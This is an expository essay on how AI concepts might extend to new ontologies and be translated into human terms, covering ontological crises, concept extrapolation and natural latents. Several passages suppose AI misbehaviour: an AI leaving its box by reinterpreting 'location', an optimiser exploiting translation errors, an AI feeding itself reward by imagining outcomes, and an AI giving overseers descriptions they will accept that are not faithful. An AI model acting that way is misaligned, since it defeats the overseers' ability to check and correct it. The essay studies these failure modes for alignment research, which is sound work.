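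In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the leading American case, military aircraft approaching an airfield in North Carolina were passing 83 feet above a family's chicken farm. Many of the chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and the family gave up the business. The Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns everything above the land up to the sky, but held that flights this low and frequent took the family's property because they interfered directly with the use of the land. The justices extended the concept of property upwards by asking what owners use land for, without setting a precise height.

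In the third case, the inhabitants of Flatland, a two-dimensional world, have drawn a rectangle and forbidden everyone to enter it. Then they discover height. Their rule doesn't settle how far up the rectangle's walls extend, or whether anyone may enter from above.

In the last case, people teach an AI to stay inside a box, with "inside" defined in terms of classical physics. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a fundamental concept. Sotala worried that it might find a way out that did not break the rule as it now understood it. The physics is not very convincing. Quantum mechanics makes almost the same predictions as classical physics for anything as large as a computer, so "inside the box" keeps a usable meaning. A plainer example would be an AI that learns to send radio signals by varying the current in its own circuits. Its hardware would never move, and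 whether it had "left" would depend on something the people who wrote the rule had not considered.

### Two rules that agree on every flat rating

Flatland is simple enough to work through exactly. Let $R$ be the set of points $(x,y)$ inside the rectangle, and let $h$ be height. Rule $A$ gives the rectangle walls of unlimited height, and rule $B$ gives it walls of height 2:

$$A:\ \text{forbidden if }(x,y)\in R \qquad\quad B:\ \text{forbidden if }(x,y)\in R\text{ and }0\le h\le 2$$

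At $h=0$ the two rules give the same result for every point, but at $h=5$ rule $A$ forbids every point above the rectangle, while rule $B$ allows them all.

Now suppose that an overseer has rated many positions, all at height 0. Both rules fit each of her ratings equally well, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{ratings})}{P(B\mid\text{ratings})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The ratings don't change the odds, and a million more wouldn't either. There is also a rule like $B$ for every other wall height, and we can't use these ratings to tell those rules apart either.

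The AI could ask her about a position at height 5. But if the AI gives her only $x$ and $y$, she will answer as if the position were on the ground. If a learning algorithm then pairs her answer with the full position, it will learn a rule that the walls have no upper limit, even though she expressed no opinion about height.

One of Sotala's readers suggested choosing the simplest extension that fits. Another warned that simplicity depends on the language a mind uses to express its rules, and that very short programs can do things people find bizarre. In the notation above, $A$ is shorter than $B$, but that is no reason to think the Flatlanders would want $A$.

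### Concepts as tools for obtaining reward

Sotala tried to answer this by asking what purpose concepts serve. He later collected the posts in *Concept Safety* (2019), whose unifying idea is that people can think of concepts and ontologies as tools for achieving their values. He took the details from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn to maximise reward in an unfamiliar environment.

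In that theory, the reward of a state is what the agent receives there, while its value also includes the rewards the agent can expect later. A state with no reward of its own might have a value of 5 if it leads to a state with a reward of 5. If four different states all lead to the same reward, a single concept covering all four is useful to the agent. Sotala's example was a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. When it played *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two screens could be close together even if the screens looked quite different, as long as the screens had similar values.

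People also come to value things for their own sake. Parents praise a child for sharing her toys, and eventually she wants to share without being praised. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

Reward explains only some of the concepts a mind forms. One commenter objected that much concept formation has nothing to do with rewards for the whole person, and Sotala noted that the brain also builds models of its surroundings without being rewarded for it. Language models, too, learn a great deal by predicting text. But Sotala's answer to conceptual expansion requires only that a mind can use reward to decide how to extend the concepts its values depend on, not that every concept began as a tool for reward.

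Sotala proposed that when a new dimension appears, the AI should reclassify the affected concepts in whichever way produces the most reward, as defined over the old model. Suppose the Flatlanders drew their rectangle because monsters inside it eat people. If the monsters can reach up to height 2, a traveller at height 5 is safe and rule $B$ is good enough. If they can fly, the walls need to be higher. Being eaten was already bad before the Flatlanders knew about height, so once the AI knows how the monsters move, it can use that old value to decide how high the walls must be.

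Sotala applied the same reasoning to the box by asking why physicists who learn quantum mechanics don't jump out of sixth-floor windows on the grounds that location is ill-defined. They still care about staying healthy and seeing their friends, and redefining location would not help with either. If they decided that food had no location, they would still get hungry. An AI has no hunger to correct it, so its designers would have to make it care about being in the box as classical physics defines it, and recognise that redefining "location" doesn't change whether it is there. Sotala admitted that he had no rigorous way to do this and only hoped that the method would extend to concepts totally unlike human ones.

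How the old rule carries over depends largely on which part of the old model the reward is attached to. If it is attached to the rectangle itself, the obvious way to apply the rule is to ignore height, which produces rule $A$. By the same logic, every aircraft that crossed a boundary on the map would be trespassing. If the reward is attached to the rectangle's purpose, the AI can work out how high the walls need to be, but only if people have told it that purpose or it has inferred it correctly.

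This approach is attractive because it lets an overseer keep judging outcomes in familiar terms. A Flatlander can say that being eaten is bad without understanding height, and the AI can use height to predict who will be eaten. Alien concepts would then appear in the AI's account of how things happen but not in the description the overseer rates. This answers the argument against human-in-the-loop specification wherever a new concept matters only through consequences that people already understand.

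The drawback is that the AI does not rate differences along the new dimension when they have no such consequences. Suppose that other creatures live above Flatland and never touch the plane. An AI with a reward defined over the old model would give the same score to a future in which they flourish and one in which they suffer. The Flatlanders might care a great deal about the difference if they knew. If harming the creatures brought even a tiny benefit on the plane, the AI would harm them, for the same reason that Soares's optimiser makes tiny dolls.

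People, by contrast, can revise their old values. Sotala mentions a parent who opposes gay rights but comes to see them differently after their own child comes out. An AI that could revise its values as freely might change them in ways nobody wanted. Tying its reward to the old model reduces that risk but also prevents the kind of change the parent goes through.

### Cannell's objections and an AI childhood

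Cannell objected mainly that the proposal moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. People would have to write the initial utility function in terms of a poor, early world model, and it would have to remain correct when the AI became superintelligent. He thought even "stay in the box" would be a bad choice, because a powerful optimiser could satisfy it in some perverse way. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem.

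Cannell also assumed that designers would assign utilities to examples of concepts, either by hand or with a learning algorithm. They would then have to decide important features of the utility function in advance, such as how it weighs rewards at different times. He contrasted this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's utility function from its behaviour. Sotala said he had deliberately left the method open because he had no good answer, and that inverse reinforcement learning might be one possibility.

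He mainly had in mind a kind of childhood, in which programmers would gradually increase the AI's power and intelligence in a training environment while telling it what was good or bad. They might also give it a humanoid body so that its concepts had a more human basis. Sotala saw two weaknesses in the idea. AI progress would have to be slow enough to allow a long childhood, and the AI would end up with values close to those of its programmers, which other people might not accept. Cannell considered it the most realistic scenario, but he expected that an AI at the level of a human child would soon learn mostly by reading, much faster than people could supervise, so people would also need ways to speed up their supervision.

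Gradual feedback also works only for outcomes that can be tried out. A child who misjudges a glass of juice soon discovers the mistake, but it may be impossible to test many of the most important outcomes of a powerful AI's plans in advance. Feedback during an AI's childhood also covers only the dimensions that the programmers can perceive, so it can fail to settle the choice between the equivalents of rules $A$ and $B$.

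Cannell's other objection was that an AI can represent an outcome by imagining it as well as by observing it. Suppose designers attach a high reward to the AI's internal representation of a flourishing world. The AI could activate that representation by daydreaming, and it has to imagine good outcomes anyway to plan for them. The reward should come only when the AI observes and believes that it has done something good. So the designers need to find the concept in the AI's activations and also distinguish a belief about the present from a plan or a fantasy. The Atari system avoids the problem because its whole world is a game that supplies the right rewards.

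Sotala also suggested training an AI to predict a vast collection of human moral judgements, which would require it to form something like human moral concepts. He thought that disagreement between people could be useful if it made the AI confident only about values that nearly everyone shares. Cannell asked how a judgement about a sentence would become a reward for events in the world, since someone would have to connect imagined scenarios with the AI's actual observations. Sotala conceded that he hadn't really thought about that part.

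### Mapping a new model onto an old one

Sotala did not say exactly how to apply an old reward to a new model, but de Blanc had already worked out a method for very small models. He called the underlying problem an ontological crisis: an agent replaces its ontology, and its original goal is not well-defined in the new one. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines how to rate a state of the room.

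De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model, $O_1$, into states of the old one, $O_0$, and apply the old utility function to the result. The translation $\phi$ gives probabilities, because a new state may not correspond to a single old one. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over old states $o$:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

To choose $\phi$, he requires that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. Let the matrix $T^x$ hold the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A$ hold the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The method minimises

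$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates from old to new without having to be an exact inverse. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices, so the version here follows his explanation in words.)

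He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a good translation from random starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs. The program matched the new end cells to the old end cells, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle cell had no counterpart, so the program split it almost evenly between the old second cell (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.

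The example works partly because the goal refers to an end of the corridor, which the agent can recognise in both models. If the old utility function had instead given 10 to the second cell and 0 to the rest, the same translation would give the new middle cell a utility of 5.03. Nobody would have judged that cell to be about half as good as the one next to it. The number would come entirely from the corridor's near-symmetry and would be the same even if the middle cell contained a pit that neither model represented.

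Colthurst (2013) also objected that if each old state covers ten finer ones, the translated utility function stays constant across those ten and then jumps. One reply was that $\phi$ can shift its probabilities gradually from one old state to the next, which smooths out the jumps. But the values between two ratings are still interpolated, and an overseer might disagree with them.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, so it doesn't cover an AI that gains a new dimension by acquiring a new sensor. In Flatland, if sideways movement works the same at every height, an obvious translation discards $h$. The old rule would then apply at every height, giving the rectangle unlimited walls. This translation would preserve predictions about $x$ and $y$ well, but that has no bearing on whether unlimited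 walls are a good idea.

### Generating several extensions

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers whose worry about the lead box Sotala took up, later developed an approach that keeps more than one extension of a concept under consideration. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, starts from the observation that most human concepts refer to bundles of correlated features. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. Modern surgery broke that correlation, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

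They call this breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A collection of posts with the same title, *Concept Extrapolation*, gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. An AI needs to take care only when extrapolating the concepts that human values depend on. This matches Sotala's account of the children, whose new distinction between height and volume hardly affected anything they valued.

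An old concept may develop into one new concept or several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong contrasts energy, which carried over fairly cleanly from Newtonian physics to relativity, with temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels. Someone who wants a "warm" house may care about its physical temperature or about how warm it feels.

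Armstrong therefore wants the AI to generate several candidate rewards. In his toy example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The faces and words always match in these pictures, so its reward could depend on either. Later the AI learns that it can change the words. It should then notice that the two don't have to match, and produce two candidate rewards instead of silently keeping one.

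The number of possible candidates is enormous. Armstrong describes a task in which every image shows the same digit twice, stacked vertically, and the AI has to say whether it is a zero or a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit would also predict the answer. If the AI then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits are the features that can vary separately. An AI can therefore learn from unlabelled experience which distinctions a rule needs to address. A Flatland AI that had seen objects off the plane could propose both $A$ and $B$, even though nobody had ever rated a point above the ground.

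The AI would then need some way to choose among the candidate extensions. For present systems, Armstrong's team asks people to choose, but he calls this a stopgap that will ultimately fail for more capable systems. He sees making sure that the candidates include the right extension as a bigger challenge. He says most of the problem is already solved if an AI is choosing between videos of happy people and actual happy people.

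He also suggests combining the candidates cautiously, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose one plan scores 100 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while a second plan scores 50 under both. Adding the scores directly puts the first plan ahead, 101 to 100. Adding their natural logarithms gives the first plan about 4.6 and the second about 7.8, so the AI picks the second, which is reasonably good under both candidates. In Flatland, a cautious AI might stay out of the space above the rectangle at every height, which satisfies both rules and gives up little unless that space contains something valuable.

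Filan objected that two extensions can be exact opposites. A larger bank balance might always be good under one, but become bad under the other once an irrelevant counter passes a certain number. No plan does well under both, and averaging them could leave the AI indifferent to everything. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal unsupported by evidence deserves little weight, and that human values rarely behave like that. He accepted that cautious combination does not really work for strictly opposed values, and described it as a placeholder for a fuller method. His reply also relies on human judgement about which changes are irrelevant, and that judgement is least reliable when the change involves a concept people lack.

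The same difficulty limits how much an overseer could help by choosing between candidates. She can choose between smiling faces and the word "happy" because she understands both. A Flatlander who has never grasped height can't say whether she prefers $A$ or $B$ as stated. She could choose if the AI explained that under $B$ some travellers would be eaten. But if the two candidates led to the same events on the plane and differed only in what happened above it, the AI would have to describe them in identical words.

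## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Premise 3 is that people can neither translate an AI's alien concepts into their own nor learn them well enough to use them to rate outcomes. There is a mathematical theory of such translation. De Blanc's method finds the best available match between two particular models, but it requires having both models. An overseer would rather know in advance which concepts are certain to carry over, whatever variables the AI uses.

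### Identical predictions from different variables

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the basic difficulty that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. For example, two models might predict the readings of thermometers at opposite ends of a sealed room. In one model, the air has a temperature and both thermometers measure it. The other model has no temperature, but treats the first thermometer's reading as a basic fact and uses it to give the odds of each reading on the second. If both models give the same probability to every pair of readings, nobody can use the thermometers to choose between them.

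In practice, different minds seem to share many concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives three pieces of evidence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain structures that appear to represent human concepts. Engineers can also graft or merge parts of different networks, which would be surprising if each network represented information in a way unique to itself. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that a concept would carry over to an unfamiliar mind, but this evidence doesn't show which concepts will.

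### Natural latents

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what they observe, perhaps separated in space or time. Alice explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with $\Lambda^B$. The theory assumes that they agree on the observables, so their models $M^A$ and $M^B$ give the same predictions:

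$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B)$$

It also assumes that each agent's latent variable explains everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

For example, the early rolls of a loaded die help predict the later ones, but only because they reveal how the die is loaded. The die's bias mediates between the early and later rolls, meaning that someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

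A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows the colour.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of two chunks of gas some distance apart. The temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of it. It satisfies mediation because chaotic motion scrambles everything else, so someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the positions and speeds of the particles in the other.

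The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. In the exact case, the proof is short. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, and fix a value of $\Lambda$. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $\Lambda'$, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing $\Lambda$ also fixes $\Lambda'$.

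If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it, whatever Bob's variable is. Alice gets this guarantee only if her variable is natural. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, just as the second model of the room used the first thermometer. This counts as mediation, because someone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about $X_1$ from $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant. It follows that two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information.

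### A coin with an unknown bias

Real variables usually satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, which is the uncertainty left about one variable when another is known. If mediation holds to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the theorem becomes

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

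In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because they are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will almost always have the same one.

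The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the guarantee is slightly loose here.

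However, the median does not determine the bias, since a majority of heads is compatible with a bias of 0.55 or 0.95. It also doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, which she couldn't predict from knowing only that most flips were heads.

### Which way the guarantee runs

Suppose an AI tracks the bias of a coin and an overseer thinks only about which side comes up more often. The AI can tell her almost perfectly which side that will be over the next 1,000 flips, and she doesn't need the concept of bias to understand the answer. If she cares only about which side comes up more often, the translation loses nothing important. But if she would care whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time, she can't express that difference in her own concepts.

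In general, a human concept that is redundant across some observations can be computed from the AI's variables if those variables explain what connects the observations and the AI's predictions match the person's. Translation in this direction is easier, and it covers questions people already know how to ask, such as whether the friend will be ill after lunch. Translating the AI's own concept into human terms requires that concept to be redundant and the human concepts to explain everything that connects the observations.

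People's concepts often explain too little for the theorem to apply. The household robot's nameless quantity might track contamination from the cheese factory, which testing any slice of the block would reveal. A person who thinks only about how long the cheese has been out of the fridge can't explain why two slices with different histories both went bad. She wouldn't have predicted it either, so she and the robot don't agree on the observables, and the theorem guarantees her nothing about the robot's quantity.

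Translation may still be possible without this guarantee. Under the converse result, for any concept that isn't natural, there is some possible mind whose variables don't determine it, but a particular mind may still have it. Language models could pick up quite arbitrary human categories because they learn from human writing, and people could share an AI's unnatural concept for a similar reason. The theory identifies concepts that are certain to be translatable, but doesn't settle whether the others are.

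### When the AI predicts better than people do

The agents only have to agree on the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, which don't have to include everything they observe. An AI could know far more about protein folding than any person and still agree with people about kitchens, in which case natural latents over kitchens would translate. But agreement is harder to assume for predictions people can't make themselves, which are what they would use an advanced AI for. Overseers most need a translation for the outcomes they are worst at predicting.

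Near-agreement between two sets of predictions isn't enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post, gives a counterexample in which a cable carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output always equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart they are. Evidence as strong as 50 heads in a row from a fair coin would bring one of them to the other's view.

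The whole message is a natural latent for Alice, because she can read it at either end and it explains why the ends match. Bob thinks there is nothing to explain, so his natural latent is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the message and Bob's contains none. Longer messages increase this difference without limit.

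Some readers of the post doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a single experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and that neuroscientists who read the paper reporting it would reorganise their concepts, even though the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. That seems right as a description of how minds work, but it makes an overseer's job harder, because an AI that has seen one decisive experiment might describe an outcome in variables that people had almost ruled out. Another reader thought that a realistic agent would keep both theories in mind, each with its own concepts, and assign probabilities to them. Bob would then at least have a concept that corresponds to Alice's variable.

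The post also describes a partial fix. Each agent builds a natural latent by drawing a fresh random sample of each observable, given the others, instead of using the obvious one. Bob's latent is then usually noise, but has a tiny chance of containing the message. The two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but for any given value of the latent, the agents' conclusions about the message differ by only about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

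In the online comments on *Natural Latents*, one reader suggested a way to use the theorem for oversight. A person and an AI would start with the same predictions about some future observations. The AI would then gather information, and the person would read off the variable she cares about from the AI's updated variables without seeing the observations herself. The person who replied agreed, but warned that the theorem doesn't hold if the two agree only approximately on the observables. The reader also noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't settle. For example, a smile at lunch doesn't reveal whether the friend is happy, so his happiness isn't redundant across photographs of the meal, though it might be redundant across two long conversations with him afterwards.

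### When there is no exact natural latent

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some feature can be determined with certainty from either one, and the observations are independent given that feature. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that most probability distributions fail this test, including any pair of imperfectly correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. It connects the problem to two older measures of what variables have in common. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that two people could both work out exactly if each saw only one of the observations. Wyner common information is the least information a variable can carry while explaining all the dependence between the observations. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal.

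In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, and 1% noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. In a simple version of this case, a lamp is on half the time and each camera reports only whether it is on. If both cameras are perfect, the state of the lamp is a natural latent of one bit. If Bob's camera is wrong 1% of the time, every combination of reports can occur, so there is nothing that both people can work out with certainty. The Gács–Körner measure then drops to zero, while the Wyner measure is still about 0.99 bits.

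The lamp's state still explains everything the cameras have in common, and Bob's report leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The lamp is a good shared concept for most purposes. But the example means that any practical use of the theory depends on how much error an overseer can accept.

These errors are also averages over the situations that normally occur. In the coin example, the translation is excellent for nearly all coins but close to useless for nearly fair ones. An optimiser would tend to find the rare cases where the translation is wrong in its favour, as with Soares's dolls. An overseer would therefore want to know the worst error among the outcomes the AI could bring about, which can be large even if the average is tiny.

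### A guaranteed translation may be out of reach

Even when the theorem applies exactly, it proves only that a function exists. Suppose an AI stored the temperature of a room in encrypted form. The stored number would determine the temperature, but a person without the key couldn't decode it. Similarly, a million pixel values may determine whether a picture contains a cat, but programmers tried for decades to write down that function and failed. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words go with which natural latents.

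The length of the translation matters too. In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI's ontology might not exist for practical purposes because it would be too long to fit inside the system. He thinks a more realistic worry is a translation that would fit but is very long, because people would then need great precision to build it into the AI. A long translation from the AI's concepts into human ones would give an overseer an unwieldy concept.

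### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Overseers may not need a guarantee that an AI's concepts can be translated if minds tend to arrive at the same concepts anyway. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, efficient ways of summarising the world are largely features of the world itself, so different minds will converge on them. As *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* explains it, people should understand an AI's concepts in familiar areas because they already use them, and in new areas because they would eventually have arrived at the same ones.

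The theory of natural latents provides some support for the idea that different minds will converge on the same concepts. A natural latent contains less information than any other variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that can pass along only limited information has a reason to use it. It is also the most informative variable that each observation reveals on its own, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single source. Wentworth and Lorell describe both points as intuitive reasons to expect convergence, but they have not proved that a training process will find these variables.

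*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* uses the hypothesis to argue that researchers would not need to understand an AI's goals or reasoning if they could read and edit its world model. They could find the variables people care about and define the AI's objective in terms of those, which would solve the pointers problem. This requires the AI's knowledge to be well organised, and the post acknowledges that it is not clear that current models meet this condition. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention the tower when writing about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The post predicts that more capable systems will be better organised, because they would need to combine facts from many areas in a single plan.

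### Measuring whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They hypothesized that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even when some process images and others process text, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As evidence, they showed pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Larger models seemed to arrange the pictures and captions more similarly.

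Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of this effect came from how researchers measured similarity. Some scores rise with a network's width, the number of activations in each layer. With thousands of activations and only about a thousand pictures, unrelated representations line up partly by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match.

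To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score, and repeated this many times. Let $\tau$ be the level that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score with the correct captions. If shuffled captions reach 0.30 and the correct ones score 0.37, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.10.

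Researchers applied calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Two of the measures, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, compare the overall geometry of the two models' representations. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its score from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance.

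Another kind of measure compares only neighbours, counting how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model match its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 1%. With this measure, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and note that a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't prove that there is none.

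*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the others are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all 1,024 items into a single network with the smallest total link length, which takes 1,023 links, and then counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairings scored above chance, and the scores closely tracked those from the neighbour measure, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

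They then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference cut the weight to about 39%, and the average scores fell to 39.2% of their original level for neighbours and 34.9% for the global links. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score. It is more telling that larger models' advantage shrank as the required agreement on distances became stricter. Networks therefore seem to share a broad pattern of which things are related, but not the detailed distances between them.

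Such a pattern could help people find familiar concepts inside a network, but ratings also depend on matters of degree, such as how much worse one outcome is than another. The test material also limits the conclusion. People chose the pictures for Wikipedia and wrote the captions, so the material would rarely require a concept that people lack.

These studies also compare networks only with other networks, which might all share distinctions that people lack. Powerful AIs might all converge on the one way of modelling the world that best suits their memory and speed, and no human might be able to follow it. Researchers have to test people to find out whether humans can understand what networks converge on.

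### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that an AI's thinking would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In his 2024 post, Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thought that if the hypothesis failed badly, Yudkowsky's pessimism would be justified. In that case, people could not make an AI follow instructions as they meant them, because the AI would have no way to represent what they meant. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that version but used fewer resources. Wentworth put the probability that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

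Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the line Wentworth had quoted. He expected noticeable overlap between an AI's concepts and human ones where the concepts serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on what is inside the mind using them. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". An AI might have no such thing as effort, and might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. Asked for more examples, participants offered "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones.

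Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective, and that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is too. If he is right, the concepts an overseer uses to judge outcomes are among the least likely to have a counterpart in the AI. The AI and the overseer could then agree about the physical events in an outcome but share no concept of what was good about it.

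One commenter objected that someone can describe what an animal values without sharing its values, so values are ordinary facts about the world. Another argued that an AI has to represent human values to predict anything that depends on human behaviour. This is a strong reply, though a limited one. A concept can depend on the overseer's mind and the AI can still learn about it, since her mind is part of the AI's environment. The theory of natural latents also applies to reflective concepts. If her words and her actions each fully revealed her values, any model that explained the connection between the two would contain those values.

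People's words and actions often point to different values, as one participant noted, so neither fully reveals what they value. Even a good representation of a person's values would not make the AI care about those values.

Another commenter argued that the extreme version of the problem would limit the AI as well as its overseers. An AI that could translate no human concepts could not learn from human books or equations, and would have to rebuild science through its own slow experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI trained on human knowledge would have a totally alien ontology. It is a weak objection to Yudkowsky's moderate version, since an AI could learn from physics textbooks while lacking any concept like "appealing".

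Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do, but suggested that the concept might still be a natural one for predicting people. He also doubted that corrigibility is reflective, since what a corrigible AI does might have a simple description that doesn't mention anyone's inner workings. He expected the first important uses of powerful AI to be in hard science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less.

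Yudkowsky suspected that most of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even if a fairly short translation of that goal exists. Wentworth doubted that this was the main disagreement, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. He hopes other methods will work, such as finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a new target. Someone would still have to find that target among the AI's own variables.

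## Whether the machine's description in human words is faithful

Even if an AI's concepts can be translated into human ones, the overseer may not receive a faithful description, meaning one that conveys in human words what the AI's internal state represents. An unfaithful description can be fluent and detailed, and can be right every time anyone checks it. If developers train an AI to give descriptions that people accept, the AI may learn to describe what people would believe instead of what its internal state represents.

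### The guarded diamond

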